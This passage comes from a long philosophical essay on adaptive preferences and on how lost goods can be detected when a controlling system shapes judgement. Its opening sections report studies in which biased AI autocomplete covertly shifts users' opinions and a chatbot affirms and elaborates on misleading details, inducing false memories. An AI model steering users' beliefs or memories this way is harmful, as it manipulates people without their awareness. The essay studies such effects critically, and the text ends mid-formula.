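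In March 2026, Jakesch, Sterling Williams-Ceci and others published two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while an AI model offered to complete their sentences with arguments in favour of testing. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. This held even for the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a smaller effect.

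In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions on subjects such as the death penalty some weeks beforehand, so they could measure how each person's views changed. People who used the biased assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither affected the shift. They did not test whether the shift lasted.

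Here the researchers did ask people what they had noticed. Most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, and according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who used it called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. This looks like Sahoo's argument on a small scale. If the assistant has persuaded someone that the death penalty should be illegal, she will judge its suggestions by her new opinion and find them reasonable. But some of the three-quarters probably agreed with the assistant from the start and would have called it balanced anyway.

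*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why people feel in control while this happens. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas that an opinionated assistant had suggested. Suppose a woman is writing about the death penalty, and the assistant offers her four arguments against it. She rejects two as weak and keeps the two she finds convincing. She has judged each argument and can defend her decisions, but she never considered the argument about deterrence that she might have thought of by herself. To notice this, she would need to compare her essay with the one she would have written without the assistant.

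### When people object and accept it anyway

In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political questions. An ordinary AI model, with no instructions to favour a side, then wrote another paragraph on each question, using the writer's own paragraph, notes or numerical rating. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and about half the time they said this was because it expressed their opinion better.

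More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. When AI had helped, readers rated the same writers 4.5 points more politically extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. The writers also seemed less angry, more optimistic and much better educated. When asked how they would feel about such changes, the writers welcomed seeming clearer, but most did not want to seem more extreme.

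These writers objected to the distortion as soon as someone described it to them, so they had not lost their standard. They didn't apply it to the paragraph on the screen. That counts against the unqualified version of Sahoo's claim, at least for people who have used these tools for only a few years.

The writers may not have noticed the distortion, or they may have noticed it and accepted it in exchange for a clearer paragraph. To find out, Röttger and colleagues showed another group of writers warnings, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. The researchers concluded that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference. But a writer can't learn from a general warning whether her own paragraph is distorted, and she may believe that AI exaggerates other people's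 opinions but got hers about right. A better test would be to show her how strangers had rated her two paragraphs and then let her choose again.

Warnings do sometimes work. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of views that most economists reject. Telling people beforehand that its training data favoured the opposing party made it less persuasive. They may have taken this warning more seriously because it linked the chatbot to a political opponent and because the chatbot was openly arguing with them. The warning did not necessarily make them better at judging what ChatGPT said, though. The researchers had told it to stay truthful, and people who distrust a source may reject its true statements along with its false ones.

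In the British study, the AI-assisted paragraphs seemed more alike than the human ones on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. Even a careful writer could not have noticed this from her own paragraph, which she saw get clearer. She would have had to read hundreds of the others. A society that values having many distinct voices could therefore lose some of them while each person felt that her own had improved.

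### Remembering where an idea came from

People who work with AI can later misremember which ideas were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with AI. When researchers later asked them whether each idea and each text had been their own work, they misremembered which was which. The woman with the essay about the death penalty might treat her conclusions with some caution if she remembered that an assistant had helped her, but if she mistook its suggestion for her own idea, she would have no reason to ask whose opinion it was.

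AI can also give people false memories of what they saw. In 2024, Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and then questioned them about it. Some of the questions were misleading, such as one that mentioned the robbers' car when they had arrived on foot. One group answered questions from an AI chatbot that agreed with their mistakes and elaborated on them. Right afterwards, this group had more than three times as many false memories as people who had answered no misleading questions, and the number was about the same a week later. People who answered the same questions on an ordinary form also had false memories, but fewer.

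In a study published the following year, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed people photographs and later showed some of them AI-altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from altered photographs had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. A phone that automatically removes strangers from holiday pictures, or makes everybody smile, might similarly lead its owner to remember a quieter beach and a happier family. She would then be comparing the present with a partly false memory of the past.

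These studies concern details that people had little reason to remember. They show how an AI system could damage a baseline, but not that any system has made people forget something they cared about. The people who saw altered photographs also had no other record to check, whereas the phone's owner could ask her husband what the beach was like.

### Wanting everyone else to leave too

People have used social media for much longer than chatbots, so they have had more time to adapt to it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied what happens when people stop using it. They asked American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. Among those willing to do it for less than $102, the researchers paid a random selection to deactivate and asked the rest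 to carry on as usual.

The people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised and they were slightly happier. Most said the break had been good for them. Afterwards, they used Facebook about a fifth less than those who had stayed, and wanted somewhat less money to leave again.

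This resembles Elster's test of reopening an option, except that the researchers took Facebook away. Before the break, people could only guess what life without Facebook would be like. Afterwards they valued Facebook less, perhaps because they had learned what they had been giving up to use it, though they may just have got out of the habit. The gain in happiness was about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 54th place, counting from the least happy. A person's mood varies far more than that from one week to the next, so hardly anyone could have detected the effect by looking back over the month, but the researchers could detect it because they had a control group.

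A much larger experiment before the 2020 American election paid Facebook and Instagram users to stay away for six weeks. Their emotional state improved too, but by even less (0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram). Neither experiment included the people most attached to these platforms, who would not have left for the money offered. They might have gained more by leaving, or missed the platforms more.

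In a 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues proposed an explanation for why people stay on a platform they can delete at any time, even if they are slightly better off without it. They asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When asked what they would want if nearly everyone at their university gave it up together, the students were on average willing to pay for this to happen, about $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

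These answers are consistent. A student who quits alone misses the jokes and the party invitations, so she wants compensation, but if everyone quits, there is nothing online to miss. An observer who saw only the first answer, or only her hours on TikTok, would conclude that she is glad it exists, when she would prefer a university without it. She has noticed that something is wrong and can even put a price on it, but she can't fix it by deleting her own account.

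These students are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system that shapes people's wants must also remove their wish to be free of it. Many of them had used such platforms since childhood. But they may not have been missing anything they remembered. A 20-year-old student has little experience of adult friendship without social media, and she may have learned from parents or newspapers that life was better before it. She can be right to want the platform gone and still have a poor idea of what it replaced.

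AI may create similar traps. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more conversation and entertainment passes through AI systems, people who avoid them will increasingly lose contact with everyone else. The results from the British writers show how this could begin. AI help multiplied the odds that readers would place a writer in a higher education bracket by 5.3, so someone who applies for a job in her own words may look less educated than applicants who used an assistant. She might know exactly why she dislikes how all the letters now sound and still decide that it's too risky to send the only one that sounds different.

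## Whose standard decides whether a change was a loss?

The applicant who dislikes how all the letters now sound learned to judge letters before writing assistants existed. Her granddaughter may grow up reading assisted letters and find the old ones clumsy. Both women could learn from an archive how letters had changed, but not which of them had the better taste.

Two larger changes raise the same problem. In 1800, a gentleman in London or New York might answer an insult by challenging the other man to a duel. A century later, hardly anyone in either city would have considered it, and nobody there misses it now. The second change is hypothetical. A single platform carries every message in a country and lets employers and neighbours read them. The first users hate this, but sixty years later their grandchildren think nothing of it and find a closed door slightly rude. The grandchildren don't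 miss their privacy either, yet many people would say that they have lost something and that the people of London and New York have not.

People who say this agree with the later generation about duelling and with the earlier one about privacy. In both cases they side with the generation that thinks as they do. A cavalry officer of 1800 might give the opposite verdicts. He could say that men who put up with any insult have lost their honour, and he might see little to regret in the loss of privacy, having lived all his life in front of servants. Replying that people had reason to value privacy and no reason to value duelling doesn't help until we know what counts as a reason.

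To decide whether a change was a loss, philosophers have looked to the judgement of people who have lived both ways, what a fully informed person would want, lists of things that are good whether or not anyone wants them, and how people acquired their preferences.

### People who have lived both ways

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that to learn which of two pleasures is better in kind, we should ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, it is the better pleasure, and if they disagree, the majority decides. He applied the same test to whole ways of living. A fool may think his life better than Socrates's, but he has experienced only his own. By Mill's test, the grandchildren in the imagined country cannot judge whether privacy is worth having, and we cannot judge what life without it is worth. We would have to ask the few who remember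 life before the platform, and any emigrants.

Such people may disagree depending on which life they are living now. In a colostomy, surgeons bring the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. They can sometimes reverse the operation. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had normal bowel function again after a reversal, and 567 members of the public online. They measured how people valued life with a colostomy by asking how much life they would give up to avoid having one, a method called time trade-off. For example, if a woman thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth as much as eight years without one, she values life with it at 8/10, or 0.8.

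Former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and their ratings were close to the public's. Current patients had presumably spent most of their lives without a colostomy, so both groups had lived both ways and pass Mill's test. The result of a vote among them would therefore depend on how many patients had had their colostomies reversed.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered their time with a colostomy and inferred how bad it was from a general belief about colostomies. This fits Ross's account of how people reconstruct their old opinions. But the former patients may also have had a worse time than the current patients. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 107 new patients for six months and found that life satisfaction rose among those whose operation was permanent, but not among those who might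 have it reversed. If the former patients in the earlier survey spent their months with the bag waiting to be rid of it, they could be remembering correctly, and the current patients could also be right about their own lives.

It is also possible that neither group is mistaken. *It must be awful for them* suggests that people rate a health condition from a reference point, usually their own present state. A healthy person would see a colostomy as a loss, while a patient who has one would see living without it as a gain, and people generally give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Even a judge who has lived both ways is in one state or the other when we ask her, so her answer may still depend on which.

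L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change people too much for this sort of comparison. She imagines someone who could become a vampire and whose friends have all done so. They love it, and they tell her that no human can understand what it is like. The friends have lived both ways, but becoming vampires may have given them their taste for the life, in which case she can't judge from their enthusiasm whether the change would be good by the standard she has now. Paul thinks having a first child is a real case, since people can't know beforehand what it will be like or what they will care about afterwards. She suggests that they can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That may help someone who is deciding whether to accept a change, but the grandchildren in the platform's country had no such decision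 to make.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the perspective of one time in her life and unobjectionable from another. The pianist who came to scorn concerts may have made himself worse off by the standard he held at thirty but not by the one he held at fifty. When a whole population changes, the two perspectives often belong to different generations, so no one has held both.

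Mill knew that people can lose the ability to enjoy something. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that dies easily, sometimes just from lack of nourishment. He thought that people who give up higher pleasures have usually already lost the ability to enjoy them, and he doubted that anyone still equally open to both kinds had ever calmly chosen the lower. By this standard, a controlling system can't make a change count as an improvement by dulling people's tastes, because people who can no longer enjoy the higher pleasures don't count as judges. But the same standard lets anyone who loves the old ways dismiss every witness who prefers the new. If a man who once had privacy says that he is happier without it, they can reply that he must have lost the capacity to enjoy it.

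A thorough system could leave no qualified judges. In *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond comes closest to being one, and he still keeps *Othello* from the public. So even a qualified judge who agrees that something good has been lost may not think anyone should bring it back.

### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers have tried to improve on real judges by imagining one who knows everything relevant. According to Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986), what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. This standard can reveal a loss without appealing to an outsider's values. Suppose a woman in the platform's country wants to be a nurse, but all twelve of her applications have been refused. Unknown to her, every hospital read a message in which she told her sister that she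 was tired of sick people. If she knew this, she would want some of her messages to be private, because she already wants to be a nurse.

A person can also want privacy for its own sake, and then facts about hospitals are not enough. The informed judge would need to know what it is like to live with and without privacy. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could have this knowledge about every life open to her. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish, for example, is not knowing other ways of life from the inside, so someone who tried it after ten other lives would not have an Amish child's experience. Sobel also doubted that she could compare the lives reliably if she lived each one, forgot it before the next, and then regained all the memories together. The memories of one life might colour her view of another, and there may be no single way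 she would react to having all of them at once.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objected that a person who took in so much information would no longer be the same sort of person, because what we make of a fact depends partly on our character. A shy woman might need to become less shy to appreciate a life of constant company, and more patient than she has ever been to appreciate a monk's life. Her informed self may therefore have quite a different temperament. If that self advises her to live in a house with no doors, she can reasonably ask why the preference of someone so unlike her should settle what is good for her, even if that person started out as her.

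The theory does deal well with some kinds of manipulation. The correct answer depends on what people would want if they knew the real facts, so a government that forges its archives can make that answer harder to work out but cannot change it. In *1984*, the Party's announcement that the chocolate ration had gone up would not change the answer, because a fully informed Winston would know that it had gone down.

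But a controlling system can also shape the character of the person who receives the information. Helmholtz, in *Brave New World*, might still laugh at Shakespeare's mothers and fathers after learning everything about families. An informed duellist of 1800 and his informed great-grandson might also still disagree about duelling, and then the theory would imply that its end was bad for one and harmless to the other. Perhaps a loss is always a loss to somebody in particular. If so, a government could make a loss disappear by raising the next generation not to mind it and waiting for everyone who did to die. Someone who finds that hard to believe probably thinks some things are worth having even if nobody wants them.

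### Goods that do not depend on wanting

Several philosophers have listed things they consider good for people, whatever those people want. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), John Finnis named life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is longer and covers what people are able to do, whether or not they choose to do it. An observer using a list like these can recognise a loss even when everyone affected is content. For example, a government that bans every choir has taken away some aesthetic experience, whatever people now think of singing.

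Duelling does badly by Finnis's list, since it kills people and adds little to the other goods on it. Privacy is harder to place because it isn't on the list. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that people need privacy to have different kinds of relationship, since a friend is partly someone we tell things we don't tell our employer. If he was right, the grandchildren have lost close friendship, which they themselves may still want. An investigator could check whether they confide in anyone and how they treat a friend differently from a neighbour. If their friendships were as close as ours, Rachels's argument would give us no reason to think they had lost anything.

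If we judge losses against a list of goods, it is unclear who has the authority to write the list. A committee of gentlemen in 1800 would surely have included honour, and might have left out the friendship of women or play among adults. Finnis and Nussbaum are more careful, but they too learned what matters from the societies they grew up in. Even a correct list might include something that a particular person doesn't care about. Railton thought that a person's good must be able to appeal to her, at least if she were rational and informed. If a woman has studied music under good teachers, understands what others find in it and is still bored, it seems odd to insist that her life is worse because she isn't in a choir.

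A defender of a list of goods can say that people disagree about medicine too, and that some of them are still right. But doctors can compare how many patients recover, while someone defending an item on the list usually argues that people in many cultures value it, or that people who have lived both with and without it would not give it up. The list then depends on the judgement of competent or well-informed people, with the difficulties that raises. Some items depend on that judgement less than others. Hardly anyone needs persuading that malnutrition is bad for the women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh, but the case for art or religion takes far more argument.

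In principle, a list of what is good for people still works when a controlling system has shaped their reflection. If knowledge is on the list, the citizens of Huxley's World State have lost something good, whatever they have been conditioned to want. In practice, somebody has to write the list and decide what falls under it. The World State could appoint a commission whose members had all learned to value comfort and stability, and they might sincerely report that the citizens have everything a human being needs. A list helps only if the people who use it learned their values outside that system, or can still be persuaded that they have left something out.

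### Wants that suit the powerful

These difficulties have led some writers to ask how people came by their preferences instead of what those preferences are. In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2005) argued that political scientists could see power when one side won an open argument and, with more effort, when one side kept a subject from being discussed. In his view, they missed cases in which power shapes what people want, so that no complaint arises. Such power may be invisible both to those who hold it and to those under it.

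One of Lukes's examples came from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on a single company, US Steel, did nothing until 1962. The company hardly had to argue, because its reputation was enough to keep people from raising the subject. The people of Gary may have stopped minding the smoke, or they may have minded it but thought that complaining was hopeless or would endanger their jobs. Either way, Lukes could call this an exercise of power against their interests only by assuming that people would rather not breathe poison. That assumption is safe, but it covers few of the things people value. If the company had shaped the town's taste in music instead, he would have had more trouble saying whose interests had suffered.

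The philosopher Bernard Williams wanted a test that made fewer assumptions about what is good for people. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) starts from the premise that might does not make right. A state that claims authority over people owes them a justification, and terrorising them into silence doesn't provide one. But people can also be "drilled by coercive power itself into accepting its exercise". Williams therefore proposed that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance, which he called the critical theory principle.

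Williams admitted that the hard part is deciding what "produced by" means. A teacher has power over her pupils, and they believe what she tells them about rivers partly because the law requires them to be in class, but that doesn't make the belief any worse. *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter in his earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*, calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". So it would be a mistake to reject every belief that comes from somebody's power. The chapter proposes asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

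We can try the chapter's test on the imagined country, stage by stage. Its people believe that open messages are fair to everyone, and almost all of them know they believe this because the platform's schools taught them to. They then notice that they have a reason to trust the schools on this subject only if the arrangement is fair. They also see that their teachers would believe it was fair even if it weren't, since the platform pays them and they went to the same schools. So the teachers' sincere belief is no evidence that the arrangement is fair.

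Geography is different because teachers have no obvious motive to mislead pupils about the course of the Danube, and pupils learn how they could check it. The people in the imagined country cannot check in this way whether open messages are fair. According to *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, they should now do more than suspend judgement. They always knew that the people who run the platform were better off than they were. Without the official justification, they are left with only that inequality and the power that maintains it, so they can reasonably conclude that the system is unjust and was unjust when they accepted it.

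That conclusion is about justice, and the test's implications for loss are less clear. A woman might go through every stage, decide that the platform had no right to read her messages, and find that she still likes leaving her door open. Liking open doors doesn't commit her to the claim that anyone had the authority to teach her to like them. She has learned that her preference is poor evidence that privacy was worthless, but she hasn't learned that privacy was valuable. Her grandmother's love of privacy is poor evidence of that too, because it came partly from cheap bedrooms and sealed envelopes, which weren't designed to find out how people ought to live.

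A system can also stop the reflection from starting. The chapter contrasts its test with a crude version of *Brave New World*, where the rulers have dulled people's thinking so much that they never ask whether the arrangement is fair. Because the question has not come up, these people hold no false justification for the test to examine, though the chapter still condemns their situation. It also points out that people's current beliefs can't be the only background for the test, since almost any belief would then survive, while a completely foreign standard would make the test pointless. The reflection has to begin with what people already think and improve from there. In societies that have been fairly closed, an outside influence often starts it.

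Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle picks out a fault in reasoning, circularity, which can occur without domination. Suppose a government conquers a neighbouring country, and its own citizens are so proud of this that they accept its right to rule them. Their acceptance results from the government's coercive power, but the government did not coerce them. Aytac concludes that the principle does not fit a theory meant to separate political rule from domination. This problem matters less to an investigator looking for a loss, because the proud citizens' approval is poor evidence that their government has treated them well, whether or not it has dominated them.

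### Hidden influence and disowned histories

Williams was mostly concerned with whether people have good grounds for accepting a government's authority. Colburn is more concerned with whether a preference is the person's own, and he asks whether an influence has to stay hidden to work. He calls influence that does "covert", and argues that it undermines autonomy because a person who can't know why she wants something has not decided for herself to want it. He draws on Roger Crisp's work on advertising. An advertisement might, for example, make a man want a car by linking it in his mind to being admired by strangers. He would laugh at the link if he noticed it, so the influence works only while he doesn't.

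This gives a plausible reason for treating the end of duelling differently. Duelling's opponents preached, published pamphlets and ridiculed duellists to their faces, and a man who gave up duelling could say what had changed his mind. But losing privacy need not involve covert influence either. A platform might put the private setting four menus deep. Its users know the setting exists and why the company has hidden it, but can't be bothered to look for it. After ten years they no longer want it, yet we might still think they have lost something. Colburn leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough to make a preference independent.

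He also describes a case, which he credits to an anonymous referee, in which someone openly chooses a covert method. She has tried and failed to change her own desires, so she goes to an expert who can change them without her noticing how. The decision is hers even though the technique is hidden. A country could do something similar if its people voted for schools that would gently wean their children off privacy, though the children would have had no part in the decision.

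In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she was attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. He also requires that nothing inhibited her self-reflection at the time, and that the reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The woman in the religious settlement who no longer wants to write to her brother might learn that the elders had been opening his letters for years and reading out only the angry parts. If she would have resisted had she known, her indifference to him is not autonomous. But she might instead say that the elders were wise to protect her. Christman's first safeguard then matters, because people who have learned from childhood that questioning an elder is sinful may not be able to reflect freely on what the elders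 do.

His account deals with controlled reflection more directly than the others, but someone still has to judge whether her reflection was free. She can't settle this by reflecting, since her ability to reflect is in question. An outsider could tell her the strongest case against the elders and see whether she can repeat it fairly, or ask what would happen to her if she agreed with it. She may still side with the elders even if she can repeat the case fairly and has nothing to fear from agreeing with it. The outsider would then have no good reason, based on the history of her preference, to overrule her.

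### Does the origin matter?

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) observes that philosophers have not agreed on what is wrong with adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that if the usual examples are bad, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He does not say whether they are bad.

The example of two imaginary sisters shows why someone might agree with him. Both prefer to eat after everyone else has finished, and both are underfed as a result. One stopped wanting to eat with the family after years of being refused, while the other has disliked company at meals since she was a baby. If eating last harms the first sister because she is hungry, it harms the second for the same reason. The first sister's preference came from being treated badly, but that doesn't make it any worse for her health than her sister's.

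A more general objection is that every preference has a cause. Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them, but people also love privacy because they are used to having walls, and despise duelling because their parents taught them to. If an outside cause were enough to discredit a preference, we would have no preferences left for judging a change. Writers who judge a preference by its history therefore need to say which causes are suspect. The accounts above pick out power that justifies itself, influence that must stay hidden, and processes that the person would have resisted.

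Even if Dorsey is right about the value of a preference, its origin can still matter to someone trying to detect a loss. Dorsey asks whether something is wrong with the preference itself, while an investigator wants to know whether it is evidence about the change. If people would have come to like the new arrangement however good or bad it was, their liking it is no evidence of whether it is good or bad. The first sister would have stopped wanting a place at the table whether or not the food there was better. The second sister's dislike of company doesn't show that eating last is good for her, but it does suggest that joining the family table would make her worse off in some way. An investigator who wanted to help would have to treat them differently, perhaps by inviting the first back to the table and leaving a full plate in the kitchen for the second.

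This also answers part of the objection that every preference has a cause. Some causes depend on how good a thing is and others don't. A man who moves from noisy neighbours to quiet ones may come to prefer quiet because he sleeps better. A man who hears every day that only criminals want quiet would come to distrust it even if it were doing him good. Both preferences have causes, but the first man's would probably have been different if noise had helped him sleep.

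Bernard Williams saw little point in judging how far past societies fell short of our standards. But he thought that people who claim to know better than an earlier society should be able to explain how it went wrong. It seems fair to ask the same of anyone who claims to know better than a later society.

The duellists' mistake is fairly easy to explain. Before his fatal duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, Alexander Hamilton wrote that he strongly opposed duelling on religious and moral grounds. He accepted the challenge partly because he thought refusing would end his usefulness in public life. If many duellists felt as he did, the custom survived much as the governments in Kuran's theory do, because each man assumed the others believed in it. Ending it would then have deprived them of little that they valued even at the time.

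If the grandchildren are mistaken, that also has an explanation, since the platform ran their schools and gained from what they learned there. But suppose they hear the whole story, spend a year abroad among people who lock their doors, and come home still preferring to leave theirs open. An outsider could truthfully tell them that their grandparents had lost something and had been right to mind. She would find it much harder to show that the grandchildren were missing anything themselves. If they asked why they should use her standard over their own, she might have to admit that hers also came from her upbringing.

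## What could show a loss when people's own judgement cannot?

The outsider's standard also came from her upbringing, but the platform that taught the grandchildren had no part in it. She may still be wrong, but the platform would not have caused her mistake.

Any check on a controlling system has to be one that the system has not shaped. A government that has banned a choir could have shaped the evidence by telling the local paper not to review the concerts, burning the back issues later, or training the historians who will one day read them. After sixty years in power, it will have influenced nearly everything in the country, but it may still publish accurate rainfall figures alongside false election results. An investigator therefore has to check, for each question separately, whether the government shaped the evidence.

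Interference doesn't always ruin a check. As an invented example, take a country where 30% of towns have lost a choir. Newspaper archives mention a choir in 90% of those towns and, through mistakes, in 5% of the towns that never had one. If the archive mentions a choir, the chance that the town lost one rises to 89%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 4%. Now suppose there is an even chance that censors went through a town's archive and removed every mention. An archive that doesn't mention a choir then lowers the chance only to 19%, but one that does still raises it to 89%, because the censors evidently missed it. An investigator who suspects censorship should therefore take little comfort from a clean archive and pay close attention to anything that survived against the censor's wishes. (This assumes that censors only delete. If they also plant stories, a mention proves less.)

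### What colonial papers preserved

In 1660 officials of the English colonies in New England noted that there was "no fear or danger" of the Wampanoag forgetting their language. According to The Harvard Crimson, there is no record of anyone speaking it after 1833. The Wampanoag still live in eastern Massachusetts. In 1993 two of them, Jessie Little Doe Baird and Helen Manning, founded a project to revive the language, although they had no speakers to interview and no recordings.

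They did have a great deal of writing. The Wôpanâak Language Reclamation Project (2025) lists the Bible that Native speakers translated and the missionary John Eliot had printed in 1663, as well as handwritten deeds, wills and petitions. Baird trained as a linguist at MIT and worked out the grammar from these documents. She and her teacher Ken Hale worked out the sounds by comparing related languages that people still spoke. The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025) reports that the dictionary has more than 10,000 words and that at least 500 students have taken classes. Baird's daughter Mae, born in 2004, grew up as the first native speaker in more than a century.

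The Bible meets the condition as evidence of grammar, even though the colonists, who were the controlling system in this case, introduced the alphabet and printed the book. Eliot wanted to change what the Wampanoag believed, so he needed verbs they could understand and had no reason to falsify the grammar. His Bible is therefore good evidence of how the language worked. It is poor evidence of what people said at home, and *Bringing Back Our Lost Language* likewise warns that it does not show how people spoke, since its purpose was to teach a foreign religion. The deeds and wills are better evidence of ordinary concerns, because Wampanoag people wrote them for their own purposes, sometimes to hold colonists to their word after the colonists had broken spoken treaties. Even these leave most people out, because at best about 30% of Christian Indians in Plymouth colony could read the language.

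The documents also left out things that every speaker had known. For example, they mostly don't mark which syllable to stress. Whamit!'s *Norvin Richards in IJAL!* (2025), from the newsletter of MIT's linguists, describes how Richards worked out the rules from the one surviving poem, a translation of the Psalms into verse. The poet's metre was uneven, but the poem was long enough for a persistent reader to find the pattern. The papers, which date from the 1700s, also had no words for modern things, so the project had to invent some.

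Above all, the documents could not provide anyone to talk to. Baird thinks about nine people now know the language well enough to help others learn it. The linguist Leanne Hinton doubts that everyone in a community will ever again speak a language in this position to each other, though she expects a few people in each generation to master it.

The Wampanoag had noticed the loss of their language, and had passed down a prophecy that it would leave and one day return. Records can also reveal a loss that people have forgotten. Alleway and colleagues describe how oyster reefs had almost disappeared across southern Australia, and people today did not know that there had once been so many. Historical research uncovered the loss, and governments and private donors then paid to restore some of the reefs.

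A system can destroy records that would reveal a loss. Many of the books printed in Wôpanâak, for example, burned after a war between colonists and Native peoples in 1675–76. Less obviously, a system can choose when the figures start. Scientists assessing snapper stocks in eastern Australia used figures that began after decades of heavy fishing, until other researchers reconstructed catches from up to 60 years earlier. The late start seems to have been unintentional, but a government could deliberately hide a decline in the same way without falsifying any figures.

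### The navigator from Satawal

Polynesian navigators once crossed thousands of kilometres of ocean without instruments, using knowledge they kept in their heads. After Europeans colonised the Pacific, European ships replaced their canoes, and some colonial governments restricted travel between islands. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia, the skill declined so far that scholars began to deny it had ever existed. In 1957 Andrew Sharp argued that the canoes would have swamped or broken up, and that nobody could have sailed them further than 480 km.

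Hawaiians who wanted to test this had no navigator of their own left. They found Mau Piailug on Satawal, a Micronesian island a mile and a half long, where people still went to sea without instruments because the land could not feed them. In 1976 he guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* 2,300 miles from Hawaii to Tahiti. He then taught a young Hawaiian, Nainoa Thompson, who navigated the same route in 1980.

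A community that has kept a skill can demonstrate it and judge whether it is done well, which no document can do. In *Ku Holo Mau / Sail On, Sail Always, Sail Forever*, published by the Polynesian Voyaging Society, Mau's pupil Thompson recalls that Mau steered different courses into the waves to let him feel how the canoe's motion changed. A written description of the swells would have left Thompson guessing whether he had felt the right thing. Mau also had a standard for judging navigation, because he had grown up among people who depended on it and could tell good from bad.

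Mau could not bring the Hawaiian version of the craft. He had learned to navigate in the northern hemisphere, and before the first voyage he had to study the southern stars in a Honolulu planetarium. Thompson spent long hours there too and took university courses in oceanography and meteorology. According to the society's *Polynesian Wayfinding*, he designed the star compass that Hawaiian navigators now memorise, which divides the horizon into 32 "houses". So the voyages showed that people could find Tahiti without instruments, but not that Hawaiians had once found it in this way. They were also a better test of the navigation than of Sharp's doubts about the boats, because the builders had made the *Hōkūleʻa* from plywood and fibreglass.

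The recovery nearly didn't happen. Thompson says that Mau was the only master both willing and able to teach people from another culture, and the National Library of Medicine's *The Legacy Continues* says he had to break with custom to do it. By 1996 Micronesia had five master navigators left, and Mau, at 64, was the youngest. Young people on Satawal were not learning the old ways, because the influences that had changed Hawaii had reached them too.

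A controlling system can therefore undermine this check just by spreading, or by cutting off contact with outsiders, as the elders of the religious settlement did. A platform or AI model used in every country would be harder to check this way than a national government, because few communities would be left that had lived without it.

When communities lose a skill at different times, one can sometimes restore it to another. In 1994 Mau told Thompson that it was too late to train his own people, but they could go to Hawaii when they wanted to learn. In 2007 he initiated sixteen navigators on Satawal, five of them Hawaiian, in the island's first such ceremony in 56 years.

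### Twenty years to see

Another check is to offer people the lost thing again, as in Elster's test of whether a preference reverses when circumstances do. People may not take up the offer at first. The students in Beijing needed months of encouragement before they read foreign news, even though they already knew how to read a newspaper. If the lost thing is a difficult skill, someone can accept the offer, try sincerely for a month, and still not find out what the skill is worth.

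After the 1980 voyage, Mau told Thompson that everything he needed to learn was in the ocean but that "it will take you 20 years to see". Sixteen years later, Thompson still called himself a student. Mau also told him that he had started too late to see it all, and that if Hawaii wanted a navigator who could, Thompson should send his children. When Mau was one, his grandfather had sat him in tide pools to feel the water move. A trial with adults may therefore understate what their children could gain.

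Simple arithmetic shows how misleading a short trial could be. On an invented scale, let a beginner's enjoyment of navigation be −2 at the start, when she is mostly seasick, and rise by half a point a year. After t years it is

enjoyment = −2 + 0.5t

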